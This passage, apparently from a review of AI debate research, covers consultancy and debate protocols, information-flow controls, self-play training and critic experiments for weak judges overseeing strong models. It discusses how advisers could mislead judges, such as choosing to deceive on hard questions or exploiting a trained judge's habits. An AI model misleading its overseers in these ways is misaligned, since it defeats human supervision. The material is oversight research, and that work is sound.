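Kenton and colleagues tested prompted versions of these ideas. For open consultancy, they reused the assigned consultancies in which the adviser defended the answer that Gemini Pro 1.5 gives by itself. They also introduced open debate, in which one debater, the protagonist, defends the model's own answer and the other opposes it. They again reused existing debates, relabelling them to show how often the judge sides with the model's own choice, so open debate has almost the same overall accuracy as ordinary debate.

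The first version of the results contained an error. Roger noticed that weak judges scored lower than they would have by always accepting the adviser's answer. The team checked its code and found that it had selected conversations by the judge's answer instead of the adviser's. Kenton and colleagues published corrected plots in July 2024. Open consultancy did better in these, and its accuracy with weak judges roughly matched that of the strong model answering alone.

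In the corrected results, judges are more accurate overall with open consultancy than with open debate when a text is hidden from them. When nothing is hidden, the strongest judge is about equally accurate under both protocols, and weaker judges are still more accurate with open consultancy. Judges do much better with open debate on questions where the model chose the wrong answer, but a little worse where it chose the right one, which an opponent sometimes persuades them to reject.

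According to Kenton and colleagues, judges found the adviser in open consultancy equally convincing whether its answer was right or wrong. Training on these verdicts would therefore risk amplifying the adviser's mistakes. Open debate reduces that risk, but judges then reject some correct answers.

The researchers' open debate still forces one side to defend an answer that the model does not believe. They suggested letting both debaters choose freely, even if they choose the same answer, and thought this might further improve the judge's accuracy. It would also make the comparison with open consultancy fairer, because the consultant there never has to argue against the model's own view.

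### What a judge earns by agreeing

Suppose an adviser that chooses its own answers is right 90% of the time. A judge who always agrees with it scores 90% without detecting any wrong answers. A second judge rejects half of the wrong answers but also a tenth of the right ones.

| Judge | Assigned consultancy | Open consultancy, adviser 90% right |
|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 50% | 90% |
| Rejects half the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones | 70% | 86% |

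In 100 questions with the adviser that chooses its answer, the second judge catches 5 of the 10 errors but rejects 9 right answers, so its score is 90 + 5 − 9 = 86. The second judge scores 20 points above the first under assigned consultancy and 4 points below it under open consultancy. Each judge behaves the same way in both columns, which differ only in the proportion of wrong answers.

Julian Michael, first author of the 2023 experiment with human debaters, made this point in 2024 in reply to *Open consultancy*. His team had assigned answers at random to measure how much useful information each protocol gives the judge. If a judge can reach 90% accuracy by deferring, no protocol can improve accuracy much, and accuracy no longer indicates how much supervision took place. He thought open consultancy was a reasonable baseline, but that researchers should compare it with a debate in which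 the model also chooses its answer, since a debater trained to win would also learn to pick the most defensible one.

Roger accepted that assigned consultancy is useful for finding out how debate works, but someone looking for the best way to get answers from an untrusted expert should still compare debate with the strongest alternative. The two also disagreed less than it might appear about what the judge should assume. In Roger's scheme, a judge that learned to trust the expert's choices would eventually give the expert full marks every time, and the expert would stop learning from training. He therefore wanted the judge to score each justification as if the answer had been chosen at random.

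Michael returned to the question in 2026 when discussing the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, which use open consultancy as their main control. He granted that open consultancy is more realistic in some ways, but argued that scalable oversight has to be tested against an adversary. Otherwise, researchers are only testing ways to arrange several model calls. A judge whose score came from agreeing with an honest adviser would have no protection against one that misleads.

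In assigned consultancy, the adviser sometimes has to mislead the judge, but the deception may be too easy to spot. Kenton and colleagues found that judges rejected wrong answers less often when the model had chosen them than when the experimenters had assigned them. They attribute this to the model erring mostly on hard questions, while random assignment also makes it defend false answers to easy ones. A deceptive adviser that could choose when to mislead would presumably also prefer hard questions. Assigned consultancy therefore includes far more wrong answers than a good adviser would give, but many of them are easier to catch than the ones an overseer most needs to catch.

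None of these results shows which answer an adviser would choose after being trained to be convincing. In the discussion of Kenton and colleagues' results, Roger said he most wanted to see an experiment that trains an adviser this way, lets it choose its side, and checks whether it learns to argue for answers that are easier to defend even when it believes they are wrong.

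## Who sees what: information flow as an experimental variable

Assigned consultancy and debate differ in several ways at once. In debate, the judge gets a case for each answer instead of just one, reads the two side by side, and sees each debater reply to the other. Any of these differences could explain why debate scores higher. To separate their effects, researchers use intermediate protocols that change who can read what, one step at a time.

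### Protocols as graphs

Such protocols are easy to describe as a directed graph whose nodes are the source text, the debaters and the judge. An arrow from X to Y means that Y can read text from X. Each arrow also has a time, because it matters whether a debater reads an opponent's statement before or after writing their own.

This general description is not standard notation. Most papers name only the single change they make, such as "sequential turns" or "no interaction". *SVR-MAD* (2026), which presents a method for discussions among several models, comes closer to the general form. It measures the resources a discussion uses partly by counting text transfers between pairs of models in a communication graph.

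In the table below, everyone can read the question, A and B argue for opposite answers, and J is the judge.

| Protocol | Arrows | What the step adds |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | story → A → J | Starting point |
| Ensembled consultancy | story → A → J₁; story → B → J₂ | An adviser for the other answer, with a separate reading by the same judge model |
| Double consultancy | story → A → J; story → B → J | An arrow from B to the judge who is also reading A |
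| Debate | As in double consultancy, plus A's opening → B's reply and B's opening → A's reply | Arrows between the two sides |

Single consultancy here means assigned consultancy in which the judge asks no questions. In ensembled consultancy, J₁ and J₂ are two separate conversations with one judge model, and the experimenter combines the scores afterwards.

Combining scores can help even when the judge is too trusting. Suppose the judge gives the right answer a probability of 70% when an adviser argues for it, but gives the wrong answer 60% when an adviser argues for that, which leaves 40% for the right answer. In single consultancy the judge is right in one case and wrong in the other, for an accuracy of 50%. In ensembled consultancy the right answer gets the average of 70% and 40%, which is 55%, so the combined verdict is correct.

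### Training by self-play

Arnesen, Rein and Michael tested all four protocols on hard QuALITY questions with two answers in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. The judge could see only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. In a debate, each side wrote its opening without seeing the other's, then wrote a second speech after reading both openings.

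The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, in a version that could read very long texts. The researchers first trained it to imitate speeches from two earlier studies, Michael and colleagues' human debates and Khan and colleagues' GPT-4 debates. They then trained it by self-play, in which the model debates a copy of itself and learns from the judge's verdicts. Self-play training included no information about which answer was right.

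In each practice debate, one side wrote two versions of its opening. After each version it wrote two versions of its second speech, which made four complete debates. The judge model gave its confidence in that side at the end of each, and a speech's score C was the average over all the debates that contained it. The researchers then adjusted the model so that its preference between two versions of a speech would match

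P(version 1 over version 2) = σ(γ(C₁ − C₂))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and γ was 7 for debate. If two openings leave the judge 80% and 60% confident, the target is about 80%. If they leave the judge 62% and 60% confident, the target is about 53%, so training hardly distinguishes between them. The usual form of this method, direct preference optimization, records only which version was better and would treat both pairs alike.

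The researchers fine-tuned the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, on human verdicts from the earlier studies. Without this step, it agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. They trained the consultants by the same procedure, but to persuade a judge who heard nobody else.

Arnesen and colleagues tested, on 433 questions, versions of each model saved at different points in training. The debaters' win rate against other versions rose from 31% before self-play to 67% at the end, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points (p < 10⁻⁶). Consultants also became more persuasive. The judge believed them 36% of the time at first and about half the time after training, but its accuracy with them showed no clear trend.

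The two kinds of training also changed how the models argued. After self-play, debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than before. Consultants quoted 70% fewer, though that figure varied so much that it was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speeches repeated quotes from their first. The researchers also showed the speeches to GPT-4o, which they had not trained as a judge. The debaters' win rates with GPT-4o and with the trained judge had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants. This suggests that the consultants had partly learned to exploit the trained judge's habits.

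### Splitting the nine points

The scores below combine all the saved versions. Arnesen and colleagues also split the questions by whether the debate model, when asked to pick a side before self-play, chose the right answer. It did on 66% of questions, which they called easy.

| Protocol | All questions | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
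| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Over all questions, the uplift of debate over single consultancy is

77 − 68 = (72 − 68) + (75 − 72) + (77 − 75) = 4 + 3 + 2

Of the nine points, four come from weighing the evidence for both answers, three from reading both cases in one context, and two from letting the sides answer each other. The judge gets the first seven without either side reading the other's case.

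The four points may reflect extra information as well as a fairer weighing of evidence. Single consultancy gives the judge two speeches and the other protocols give four, so the judge learns more about the story from the others. Khan and colleagues guarded against this in their comparison by limiting a consultant to 300 words per turn and each debater to 150, so that every transcript had the same total word limit. They were also concerned that model judges favour longer arguments, including weaker ones.

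Arnesen and colleagues say the last step may be small either because the debaters do not meaningfully refute each other or because the judge gains nothing from reading their refutations. The transcripts contain at least the appearance of refutation. In one debate about why a family is travelling, a debater claims that they are missionaries and quotes a character's plan to have many children. The other debater objects that the quotation is about having children and that the story mentions no religious motive. Yet the judge was equally accurate with one-turn debates, in which neither debater can reply.

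The two points are also an unreliable measure of what replies contribute, because debate and double consultancy differ in training as well as in who sees what. The consultants had trained only to persuade a judge who heard one side, and double consultancy presented their speeches to the judge differently without retraining them.

The one-turn experiments help separate the effect of replies from the effect of training. With one turn, neither side sees the other's argument, so debate and double consultancy give the judge the same kind of transcript. At the start of self-play, the judge was equally accurate with both. In the second half of training, the judge was more accurate with every version of the debate model than with any version of the consultant, and the difference was significant for all but the last consultant. That advantage can only come from how the models trained. If training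 had the same effect in the two-turn experiment, replies could account for less than two points, or for none.

The results split by difficulty suggest the opposite. The last step adds 0.3 points on easy questions but 3.7 on hard ones, where it adds more than either of the other steps. Replies might therefore matter most where the debater model tends to be wrong. However, only about 147 questions were hard, and training could also explain the difference. Showing the judge speeches from the same trained models, with and without letting the models see each other's speeches, would show whether replies or training explain it.

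Better debaters might also benefit more from replying. The debaters in this study were a much smaller model than the judge, and their only advantage was that they could read the story. GPT-4 Turbo may well be able to spot most of the flaws that an 8-billion-parameter model could point out.

### Turn order

When debaters write in sequence, the second speaker can read the first speaker's argument for the current round before writing, and can attack the first speaker's closing argument without facing a reply. Simultaneous writing removes both advantages because neither debater sees the other's current argument. Kenton and colleagues compared the two arrangements, found no significant difference in the judge's accuracy, and took this as a sign that the asymmetry is unimportant.

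Speaking second could still be an advantage without changing average accuracy. If judges were right 80% of the time when the honest debater spoke second and 60% when it spoke first, the average would be 70%, the same as if they were right 70% of the time in either order. The honest player did benefit from going second in the digit-image game of Irving and colleagues, but the players in that game used a search program, which probably made them better at exploiting the last move than a prompted language model is.

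### Questions from the judge

An arrow from the judge to the debaters means the judge can ask them questions. Questions have not improved accuracy in debate, and Khan and colleagues' model judges did worse with them. The researchers were surprised that questions did not help, because a judge can use them to focus the debaters on whatever is still unclear.

Questions may be more useful in consultancy than in debate. When Khan and colleagues ran the protocols for up to six rounds, model judges became more accurate with more rounds of consultancy but not of debate. Both honest and dishonest consultants became less persuasive over the rounds. Khan and colleagues suggested that asking questions made the judge less likely to agree with the consultant, although each round also added new text.

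A judge's questions are still a poor substitute for an opponent. Khan and colleagues found that in 74% of human judges' wrong verdicts after consultancy, the judge had failed to extract key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. An opponent who has read the story knows which passages the consultant is leaving out, whereas the judge has to guess.

This difference affects how to read Kenton and colleagues' comparison of debate and consultancy. Their judge questioned the consultant between rounds but not the debaters, because Khan and colleagues had found questions unhelpful in debate. If questions do help in consultancy, debate's lead would have been larger if neither protocol had included them.

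### Verified quotations

A verified quotation gives the judge a passage from the story that a debater can choose but cannot alter. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, software compared each quotation with the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and marked it as verified if the words matched exactly. The judge's prompt included an instruction to trust only verified quotations.

Khan and colleagues ran debates and consultancies with GPT-4 Turbo in every role, showing the judge quotations alone, arguments alone, or both. In both protocols, the judge was most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with both, and least accurate with arguments alone. Without quotations, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a different story. But letting debaters write freely made the side with the wrong answer more persuasive even when quotations were included. The researchers kept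 the arguments in their main experiments because people find them more natural to read.

This agrees with the 2022 experiments of Parrish and colleagues, in which selected snippets helped the judge and the accompanying arguments did not. It also means that when the judge can't see the story, much of debate's uplift depends on which passages the debaters select. Of the 16 human judges surveyed, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the side with the right answer had chosen its quotations badly.

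Checking a passage's wording does not prove that it supports the claim, as the dispute about the missionary family shows. Many subjects also have no single text to quote from. Khan and colleagues suggested that debates on mathematics might need access to simulators and debates on physics could rely on experimental data.

### Private reasoning

Language models often do better if they can write out their reasoning before they answer. Khan and colleagues gave each debater a private scratchpad for this, and Kenton and colleagues showed the judge only the debater's argument, not the reasoning before it. In the graph, the scratchpad is a node that only its owner can read.

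Both studies kept this reasoning private, so they cannot show how much a judge would gain from reading it. Showing it to the judge might make the task too easy with current models. Khan and colleagues found that models defending a wrong answer often conceded the debate, even in statements written for the judge, and private notes would probably contain more of these admissions. A model trained to win might leave them out if it were told that the judge could read its notes.

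### Discussion without a judge

Much of the research on "multi-agent debate" involves no separate judge. Several models answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own and then usually take a majority vote. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) distinguishes this use of debate, which aims to produce better answers, from debate for oversight. In the graph, the arrows run between the debaters, and a vote-counting rule replaces the judge. A gain in accuracy from such a discussion does not show that a weaker overseer could have told which model was right.

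The natural control is a vote on the models' first answers, which they give without reading one another's. Researchers call this majority voting, or self-consistency when all the answers come from one model. It removes every arrow from one model to another, and there are 30 of these in each round of discussion when six models all read one another.

Voting explains much of what researchers have credited to discussion. According to Kenton and colleagues, a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues found that debate did no better on reasoning tasks than majority voting with the same number of model responses. *Debate or Vote* (2025) separated the effect of having several answers from that of communication, and attributed most of the gains to voting. For Qwen2.5-7B, voting alone raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 72.1% to 76.9%. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful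 Cases* (2026) found that debate beat voting only slightly on average, because its gains on some questions were largely offset by losses on others.

Voting doesn't control for the chance to reconsider, since a model may change its answer simply because someone asks again. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) therefore compared debate among copies of one model with a condition in which each copy reviewed its own answer alone. In one comparison, reviewing alone scored 65.3% and debate 62.0% (p = 0.002). Debate did increase agreement. On a set of hard mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B reached 83.5% consensus after debate and 73.0% after reviewing alone.

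The same study measured how often a model abandoned a right answer after reading the others (v) and how often it corrected a wrong one (r). If a share a of the models start with the right answer, reading the others changes that share by

(1 − a)r − av

On the mathematics problems, v was 70% for Ministral-3-8B. If discussion turned 70% of right answers wrong, it would lower the share of models with the right answer whenever more than about 59% started with it, even if every wrong answer were corrected. The effect differed between subjects, so 70% is not a general rate for discussion among models.

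Other experiments vary how much of a message a model sees. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), a model first reconsiders alone, then sees only which answers the others chose, and then sees their reasoning as well, much as the steps from single consultancy to debate add one thing at a time. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) found that another model's reasoning has more influence than its bare answer. It also found that models often settled on an answer before writing any reasoning of their own. A model interrupted right after reading the others' messages frequently gave the changed answer that it would otherwise have reached after the debate. Neutral filler text did not have this effect.

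An arrow shows only that a model can read a message, which may not affect the model's answer. Qian had groups of two or three models discuss 50 questions of political and social opinion. Models ended on the option they had first chosen in 92.2% to 96.6% of cases, depending on which models took part. Instructions to be friendly or hostile greatly changed how much agreement the models expressed, but few models changed their answers. These questions have no right answer, and models might change their answers more readily on questions that have one.

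*The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (Zargari Marandi, March 2026) compared three patterns of communication with a no-interaction control. Three models forecast the effect of each of 20 world events on US inflation in two rounds, and the experiment ran five times per event. The prompts and models were the same under every pattern.

| Pattern | What each model can read | Peer references | Diversity | Consensus |
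|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within-round | What others have already written in this round | 0.320 | 0.663 | 0.434 |
| Cross-round | What others wrote in the previous round | 0.282 | 0.640 | 0.359 |
| Rank-adaptive | As in cross-round, but a judge model influences the order and silences the lowest-ranked model | 0.256 | 0.639 | 0.647 |
| No interaction | Only its own answers | 0 by design | 0.717 | 0.325 |

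Peer references are the share of turns in which a model names another and uses a word such as "agree" or "challenge". Diversity measures how little vocabulary the responses have in common. Consensus measures how much the spread of the forecasts narrows:

consensus = max(0, min(1, 1 − final variance / first variance))

All three communication patterns significantly reduced diversity compared with the control. The difference in peer references between the within-round and cross-round patterns could be due to chance (p = 0.069). None of these results measures forecast accuracy.

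The control matters most for consensus. The cross-round score of 0.359 is not enough to show that discussion brought the models together, because models in the control, which could not read one another, scored 0.325. One reason is that the formula counts any narrowing of the forecasts as consensus and any widening as zero, so random changes alone give a positive average. Only the rank-adaptive pattern scored significantly higher than the control. Part of its lead may come from silencing a model in the final round, because losing an outlying forecast would narrow the spread even if no model changed its forecast.

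## Adding a critic to an answer the judge can already see

Even when the judge can read everything the debaters can, leaving no hidden evidence to quote, a debater can point out a mistake in an answer the judge was about to accept. In a May 2026 preprint, Elasky and colleagues measured how much such a critic adds, using programming problems and visual puzzles whose answers software can check. A strong model proposed an answer and a weaker judge labeled it right or wrong, and they treated that verdict as a possible training reward.

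Two of them, Elasky and Nakasako, had already reported discouraging results from similar experiments in February 2026, in which GPT-5-mini debated before GPT-5-nano, and Qwen3-8B before the smaller Qwen3-4B. Judges were less accurate after debate than after the matching form of consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, and more accurate in only one. Judges who saw the proposed answers but no arguments did at least as well in nearly every condition. Debate did worst on programming problems where two GPT-5-mini proposers both gave wrong answers. On these, the judge was right 62% of the time after consultancy and 11% after debate, apparently because it assumed that one of the two confident debaters must be right.

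For the May experiments, the researchers used one proposer and one critic instead of two rival proposers. They also changed the programming problems. They audited the earlier benchmark, BigCodeBench, and found at least one flaw in the instructions or tests of 646 of its 1,140 tasks. A judge who approves sound code is marked wrong if the test is broken, and Elasky and colleagues blamed such flaws for the high rate of false endorsements in the February debates.

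### From the bare answer to a full debate

The proposer writes an answer, and a critic, a copy of the same model, reads it and decides for itself whether to agree. Both can win if the answer is right and the critic agrees. They then give two rounds of speeches, writing simultaneously in each round, and the judge decides whether the answer is right.

| Condition | What the judge reads |
|---|---|
| Direct answering | The problem |
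| Answer-only control | The problem and the proposer's answer |
| Open consultancy | The problem, the answer, and the proposer's speeches defending it |
| Critic's opening only | The problem, the answer, and the critic's verdict with its reasons |
| Full debate | The problem, the answer, the critic's opening, and speeches from both sides |

Open consultancy adds only a defence to the answer-only control, and the critic's opening adds only an independent check. Comparing full debate with open consultancy therefore shows what the critic contributes once the proposer has defended itself, and comparing it with the critic's opening shows what the later speeches contribute. The researchers preferred open to assigned consultancy because the adviser in open consultancy never has to defend an answer it would reject.

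The programming problems came from CodeContests+, a collection of competition problems with improved tests. Elasky and colleagues sampled 1,000 and kept the 976 that did not time out. The puzzles were the 120 in the evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2, where the solver works out a rule from example grids and must produce the exact output grid. A June 2026 revision of their post about the work, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), added mathematics problems.

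| Task | Debater, and share it solves alone | Judge, and share it solves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, 73.7% | Qwen3.5-35B, 65.2% |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B, 67.7% | gpt-oss-20B, 59.0% |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B, 65.2% | Qwen3-4B, 52.0% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 62.5% | Gemini 3 Flash, 12.5% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, 60.5% | Claude Opus 4.5, 28.8% |

The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for spotting right answers and for spotting wrong ones. A judge therefore gets little credit for approving everything. In a comment on the post, Michael worried that using this metric could favour debate.

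### Three gains and two nulls

Debate beat open consultancy by 14 to 16 points on three of the five original pairings and made no measurable difference on the other two. A point is 0.01 macro-F1, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Debater / judge | Answer-only | Open consultancy | Critic's opening only | Full debate | Uplift over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B, programming | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 | +14.0 [10.5, 17.8] |
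| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash, puzzles | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 | +14.0 [6.1, 22.7] |
| Opus 4.6 / 4.5, puzzles | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 | +15.7 [6.2, 25.8] |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B, programming | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 | +1.4 [−0.9, 3.7] |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B, programming | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 | −0.2 [−3.4, 3.1] |

In the three successful pairings, debate also beat the answer-only control, by 15 to 19 points. These are large gains for a setting with no hidden text, where Kenton and colleagues found little or no benefit over the judge working alone. The two null results do not rule out a small gain, since Elasky and colleagues calculated that they had an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 3.3 points for gpt-oss and 4.6 for the smaller Qwen pair.

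Most of the improvement over consultancy came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. The next table shows false endorsements (the judge accepts a wrong answer) and false rejections (the judge rejects a correct one), each as a percentage of all verdicts.

| Debater / judge | Answer-only: endorsed / rejected | Open consultancy: endorsed / rejected | Full debate: endorsed / rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
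| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 17.0 / 4.7 | 16.0 / 3.5 | 8.7 / 3.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 13.3 / 10.8 | 18.3 / 0.8 | 8.3 / 0.0 |
| Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 16.0 / 21.0 | 27.7 / 2.5 | 18.5 / 0.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 13.0 / 3.7 | 13.5 / 4.6 | 13.5 / 3.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 11.3 / 13.8 | 13.3 / 10.3 | 14.9 / 7.5 |

False endorsements fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points in the three successful pairings. About 26% of the larger Qwen model's programs were wrong, so when false endorsements fell from 16.0% to 8.7% of all verdicts, its judge went from approving roughly 61% of the wrong programs to approving 33%. The researchers consider false endorsements the more important error for training because they reward bad work, whereas false rejections only withhold a reward from good work.

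The measured effect of debate on Opus 4.5 depends on the control. Compared with consultancy, debate cut false endorsements from 27.7% to 18.5%. Compared with the answer-only control, it raised them slightly, from 16.0% to 18.5%, and nearly eliminated false rejections. Opus often rejected right answers when it had only the grid to judge them by. The proposer's explanation prevented most of those rejections but also led Opus to endorse more wrong answers, and adding the critic reversed much of that increase.

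### A second adviser and later speeches

Debate uses more computation than consultancy with one consultant, so its gain could come from running a strong model more often. Elasky and colleagues checked this on programming problems by adding a second consultant, who wrote and defended its own answer without seeing the first one's work. For the larger Qwen pair, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.717, still far below the 0.833 for debate, and the rise could be due to chance (p = 0.24). For the smaller pair, the score fell from 0.694 to 0.638 (p = 0.003).

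Extra computation for advocacy therefore does not explain the larger Qwen pair's gain. But the second consultant defends its own answer and never assesses the first answer, so the control does not show that an exchange of arguments is necessary. The control also covers only the two Qwen pairings, and the researchers called it preliminary. They left for later work a similar test on the puzzles, where two of the three gains occurred.

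The critic's opening accounted for the whole gain. In the three successful pairings, scores with the full debate and with the critic's opening alone differed by 1.0 to 1.3 points, none of which was significant, and the judge gave the same verdict in both conditions on 94% to 99% of the problems. Later speeches changed more verdicts for the smaller Qwen pair, moving 104 from rejection to endorsement and 28 the other way, but they did not improve the score.

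The critic reads the answer before writing, so its opening is already a reply. In the one-turn debates of Arnesen and colleagues, by contrast, neither side had seen the other's argument. Continuing the exchange after the first criticism added nothing measurable here. The researchers estimate that stopping there, with only the critic's opening and a verdict, costs $0.76 per puzzle with the Opus models, compared with $1.48 for consultancy and $1.55 for full debate.

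Elasky and colleagues limited this conclusion to models they had only prompted. A debater trained to win might learn to use later rounds better, and their experiments could not have detected that improvement.

### When a critic helps

To explain why the critic helped some judges and not others, the researchers first considered the generator–verifier gap, the difference between how well a model checks answers and how well it produces them. All the debater models were better at checking. They solved 60% to 74% of the problems and classified 76% to 91% of proposed answers correctly. But the gap was also large in the two pairings where debate failed, so it cannot explain why the critic helped only some judges.

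Elasky and colleagues proposed instead that debate helps when the critic gives the judge a "usable advantage". The critic must classify answers better than the judge does from the answer alone, and the judge must check the criticism rather than just summarize it. The table below compares critic and judge by macro-F1. The critics' scores are calculated from the hits and errors reported in the paper.

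| Debater / judge | Critic | Judge, answer-only | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.856 | 0.661 | +19.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.898 | 0.719 | +17.9 |
| Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.741 | 0.621 | +12.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.731 | 0.789 | −5.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.735 | 0.729 | +0.6 |

The comparison fits the results, but it would fit almost automatically if judges copied the critic. A judge that always adopted the critic's verdict would get the critic's score, so its uplift over the answer-only control would equal the difference in the last column. In the successful pairings, the judges' scores after debate were indeed within about three points of the critics' scores.

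Whether judges checked the criticism is harder to measure. The researchers had Claude Opus read transcripts and record, among other things, whether the judge had worked through the problem for itself. These are the percentages of correct verdicts in which it had:

| Debater / judge | Answer-only | Open consultancy | Critic's opening only | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
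| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

The gpt-oss and smaller Qwen judges checked much less once a critic had spoken. On the programming problems, each figure comes from 51 to 89 transcripts and has a margin of error of 10 to 13 percentage points, which is small compared with the drop for gpt-oss. However, no person had checked the labels that Claude Opus assigned.

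Two programming problems illustrate the difference. One asked for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The proposer's program rejected a request only if s was below n or above the maximum, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Given only the program, the larger Qwen judge retraced the sample inputs, added one trivial case, and approved the program. After the critic explained the correct minimum, the judge rederived it and tried n = 3 and s = 3. A three-node tree has a total of at least 5, so the request was impossible, and the judge rejected the program.

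In the other case, a gpt-oss program printed 4 instead of 1 for the input n = 0. The critic identified this input, though it misstated what the program would print. The judge replied with a table of checks in which it wrongly claimed that the program had a special rule for n = 0 and printed 1, and it approved the program with 99% confidence.

### How far five pairings go

Five pairings are too few to establish the condition. An irrelevant trait that ranked the five at random would put the two failures at the bottom one time in ten. The researchers also checked more than one explanation against the same results, which makes a chance fit more likely. They described the condition as a hypothesis that their experiments support.

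The experiments also can't show whether both parts of the condition matter. The critic was clearly better than the judge and the judge usually checked in all three successes, and neither was true in the two failures. Researchers would need to test a superior critic with a judge that doesn't check, and a careful judge with a critic no better than the judge. The successes were also the most capable pairings, and two of them were the only ones tested on puzzles, so general ability or the type of task could explain the results instead.

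The June revision casts further doubt on how much the judges' checking contributes. For the larger Qwen pair, Elasky and colleagues reported that the judge's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The corresponding figures were 0.903 and 0.564 for gpt-oss, and 0.775 and 0.522 for the smaller Qwen pair. They concluded that much of debate's benefit probably comes from the critic's greater skill, with the judge "likely just rubber stamping" what the critic says.

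This is hard to reconcile with a verification rate of 98% for the larger Qwen judge. Part of the explanation may be that the rates cover only correct verdicts, whereas copying does harm when the critic is wrong. A judge can also perform the steps of a check without testing anything decisive, as happened with the tree problem before the critic spoke. On the other hand, the problems that a critic gets wrong are probably harder, so a judge would do worse on them even if it ignored the critic.

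A useful control would show the judge the critic's verdict without its reasons. If the judge did as well as it does with them, the reasons would add nothing to the verdict. The result would be relevant to Michael's objection that these experiments lack an adversary, since the critic had no incentive to mislead a judge that copied its verdict.

### Stronger judges and simpler instructions

The gain also depended on how well the judge could do without a critic. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence, trace an example for itself, and reject a program only if it found a specific input on which the program failed. These instructions sometimes led the judge to invent errors. In one debate, both debaters correctly considered a program sound, but the judge rejected it because it thought the program overwrote the end of a list, which the previous line prevented.

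Elasky and colleagues therefore used simpler instructions to rerun the verdicts on the larger Qwen model's debates. They also tried the 122B model as the judge, which made the judge the same size as the debaters.

| Judge and instructions | Answer-only | Open consultancy | Full debate | Uplift over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, original | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | +14.0 |
| 35B, simpler | 0.746 | 0.774 | 0.847 | +7.3 |
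| 122B, original | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.837 | +3.3 |
| 122B, simpler | 0.788 | 0.820 | 0.839 | +1.9 (not significant) |

Debate scored almost the same in all four rows, while consultancy improved by up to 13 points. About half of the original 14-point uplift therefore came from instructions that made the judge do worse when it had no critic. The researchers took 7.3 points as the better estimate for this pairing. They did not repeat the test on the puzzles, so the uplifts for Gemini and Opus may also depend on the instructions.

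Simpler instructions lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores in every condition, partly because the judge more often produced verdicts that the software could not read. With either set of instructions, debate had no significant advantage over consultancy for that pair.

### Mathematics and the two controls

In the first version of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal said they had left out mathematics problems graded only by their final answer because models in trial debates often reached the right answer through nonsensical steps, even on olympiad problems released only a few months earlier. A critic could therefore find a real flaw in the reasoning behind an answer that the judge should approve.

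They nevertheless added such problems in June, combining three sets of olympiad-style questions. Each pairing had 721 to 745 problems that could be compared across all conditions.

| Debater / judge | Answer-only | Open consultancy | Critic's opening only | Full debate | Uplift over consultancy | Uplift over answer-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 | +15.5 | +4.9 |
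| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 | +6.4 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 | +3.4 | −5.0 |

For gpt-oss, the judge scored 0.746 with debate and 0.682 with consultancy, so a study with consultancy as its only control would report a gain. But the judge scored 0.750 when it read only the answer. Adding the proposer's defence lowered the score by 6.8 points, and adding the critic raised it by 6.4. For the smaller Qwen pair, the defence lowered the score from 0.625 to 0.541, and the critic raised it only to 0.575. In both pairings, debate scored higher than consultancy but lower than the answer-only control. In transcripts from their less capable models, Elasky and colleagues found that consultancy led judges to agree wrongly with the proposer much more often than debate or the answer alone did.

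An answer-only control by itself would show that debate had no net effect for gpt-oss, but it wouldn't show that the proposer's speeches hurt the judge and the critic made up for it.

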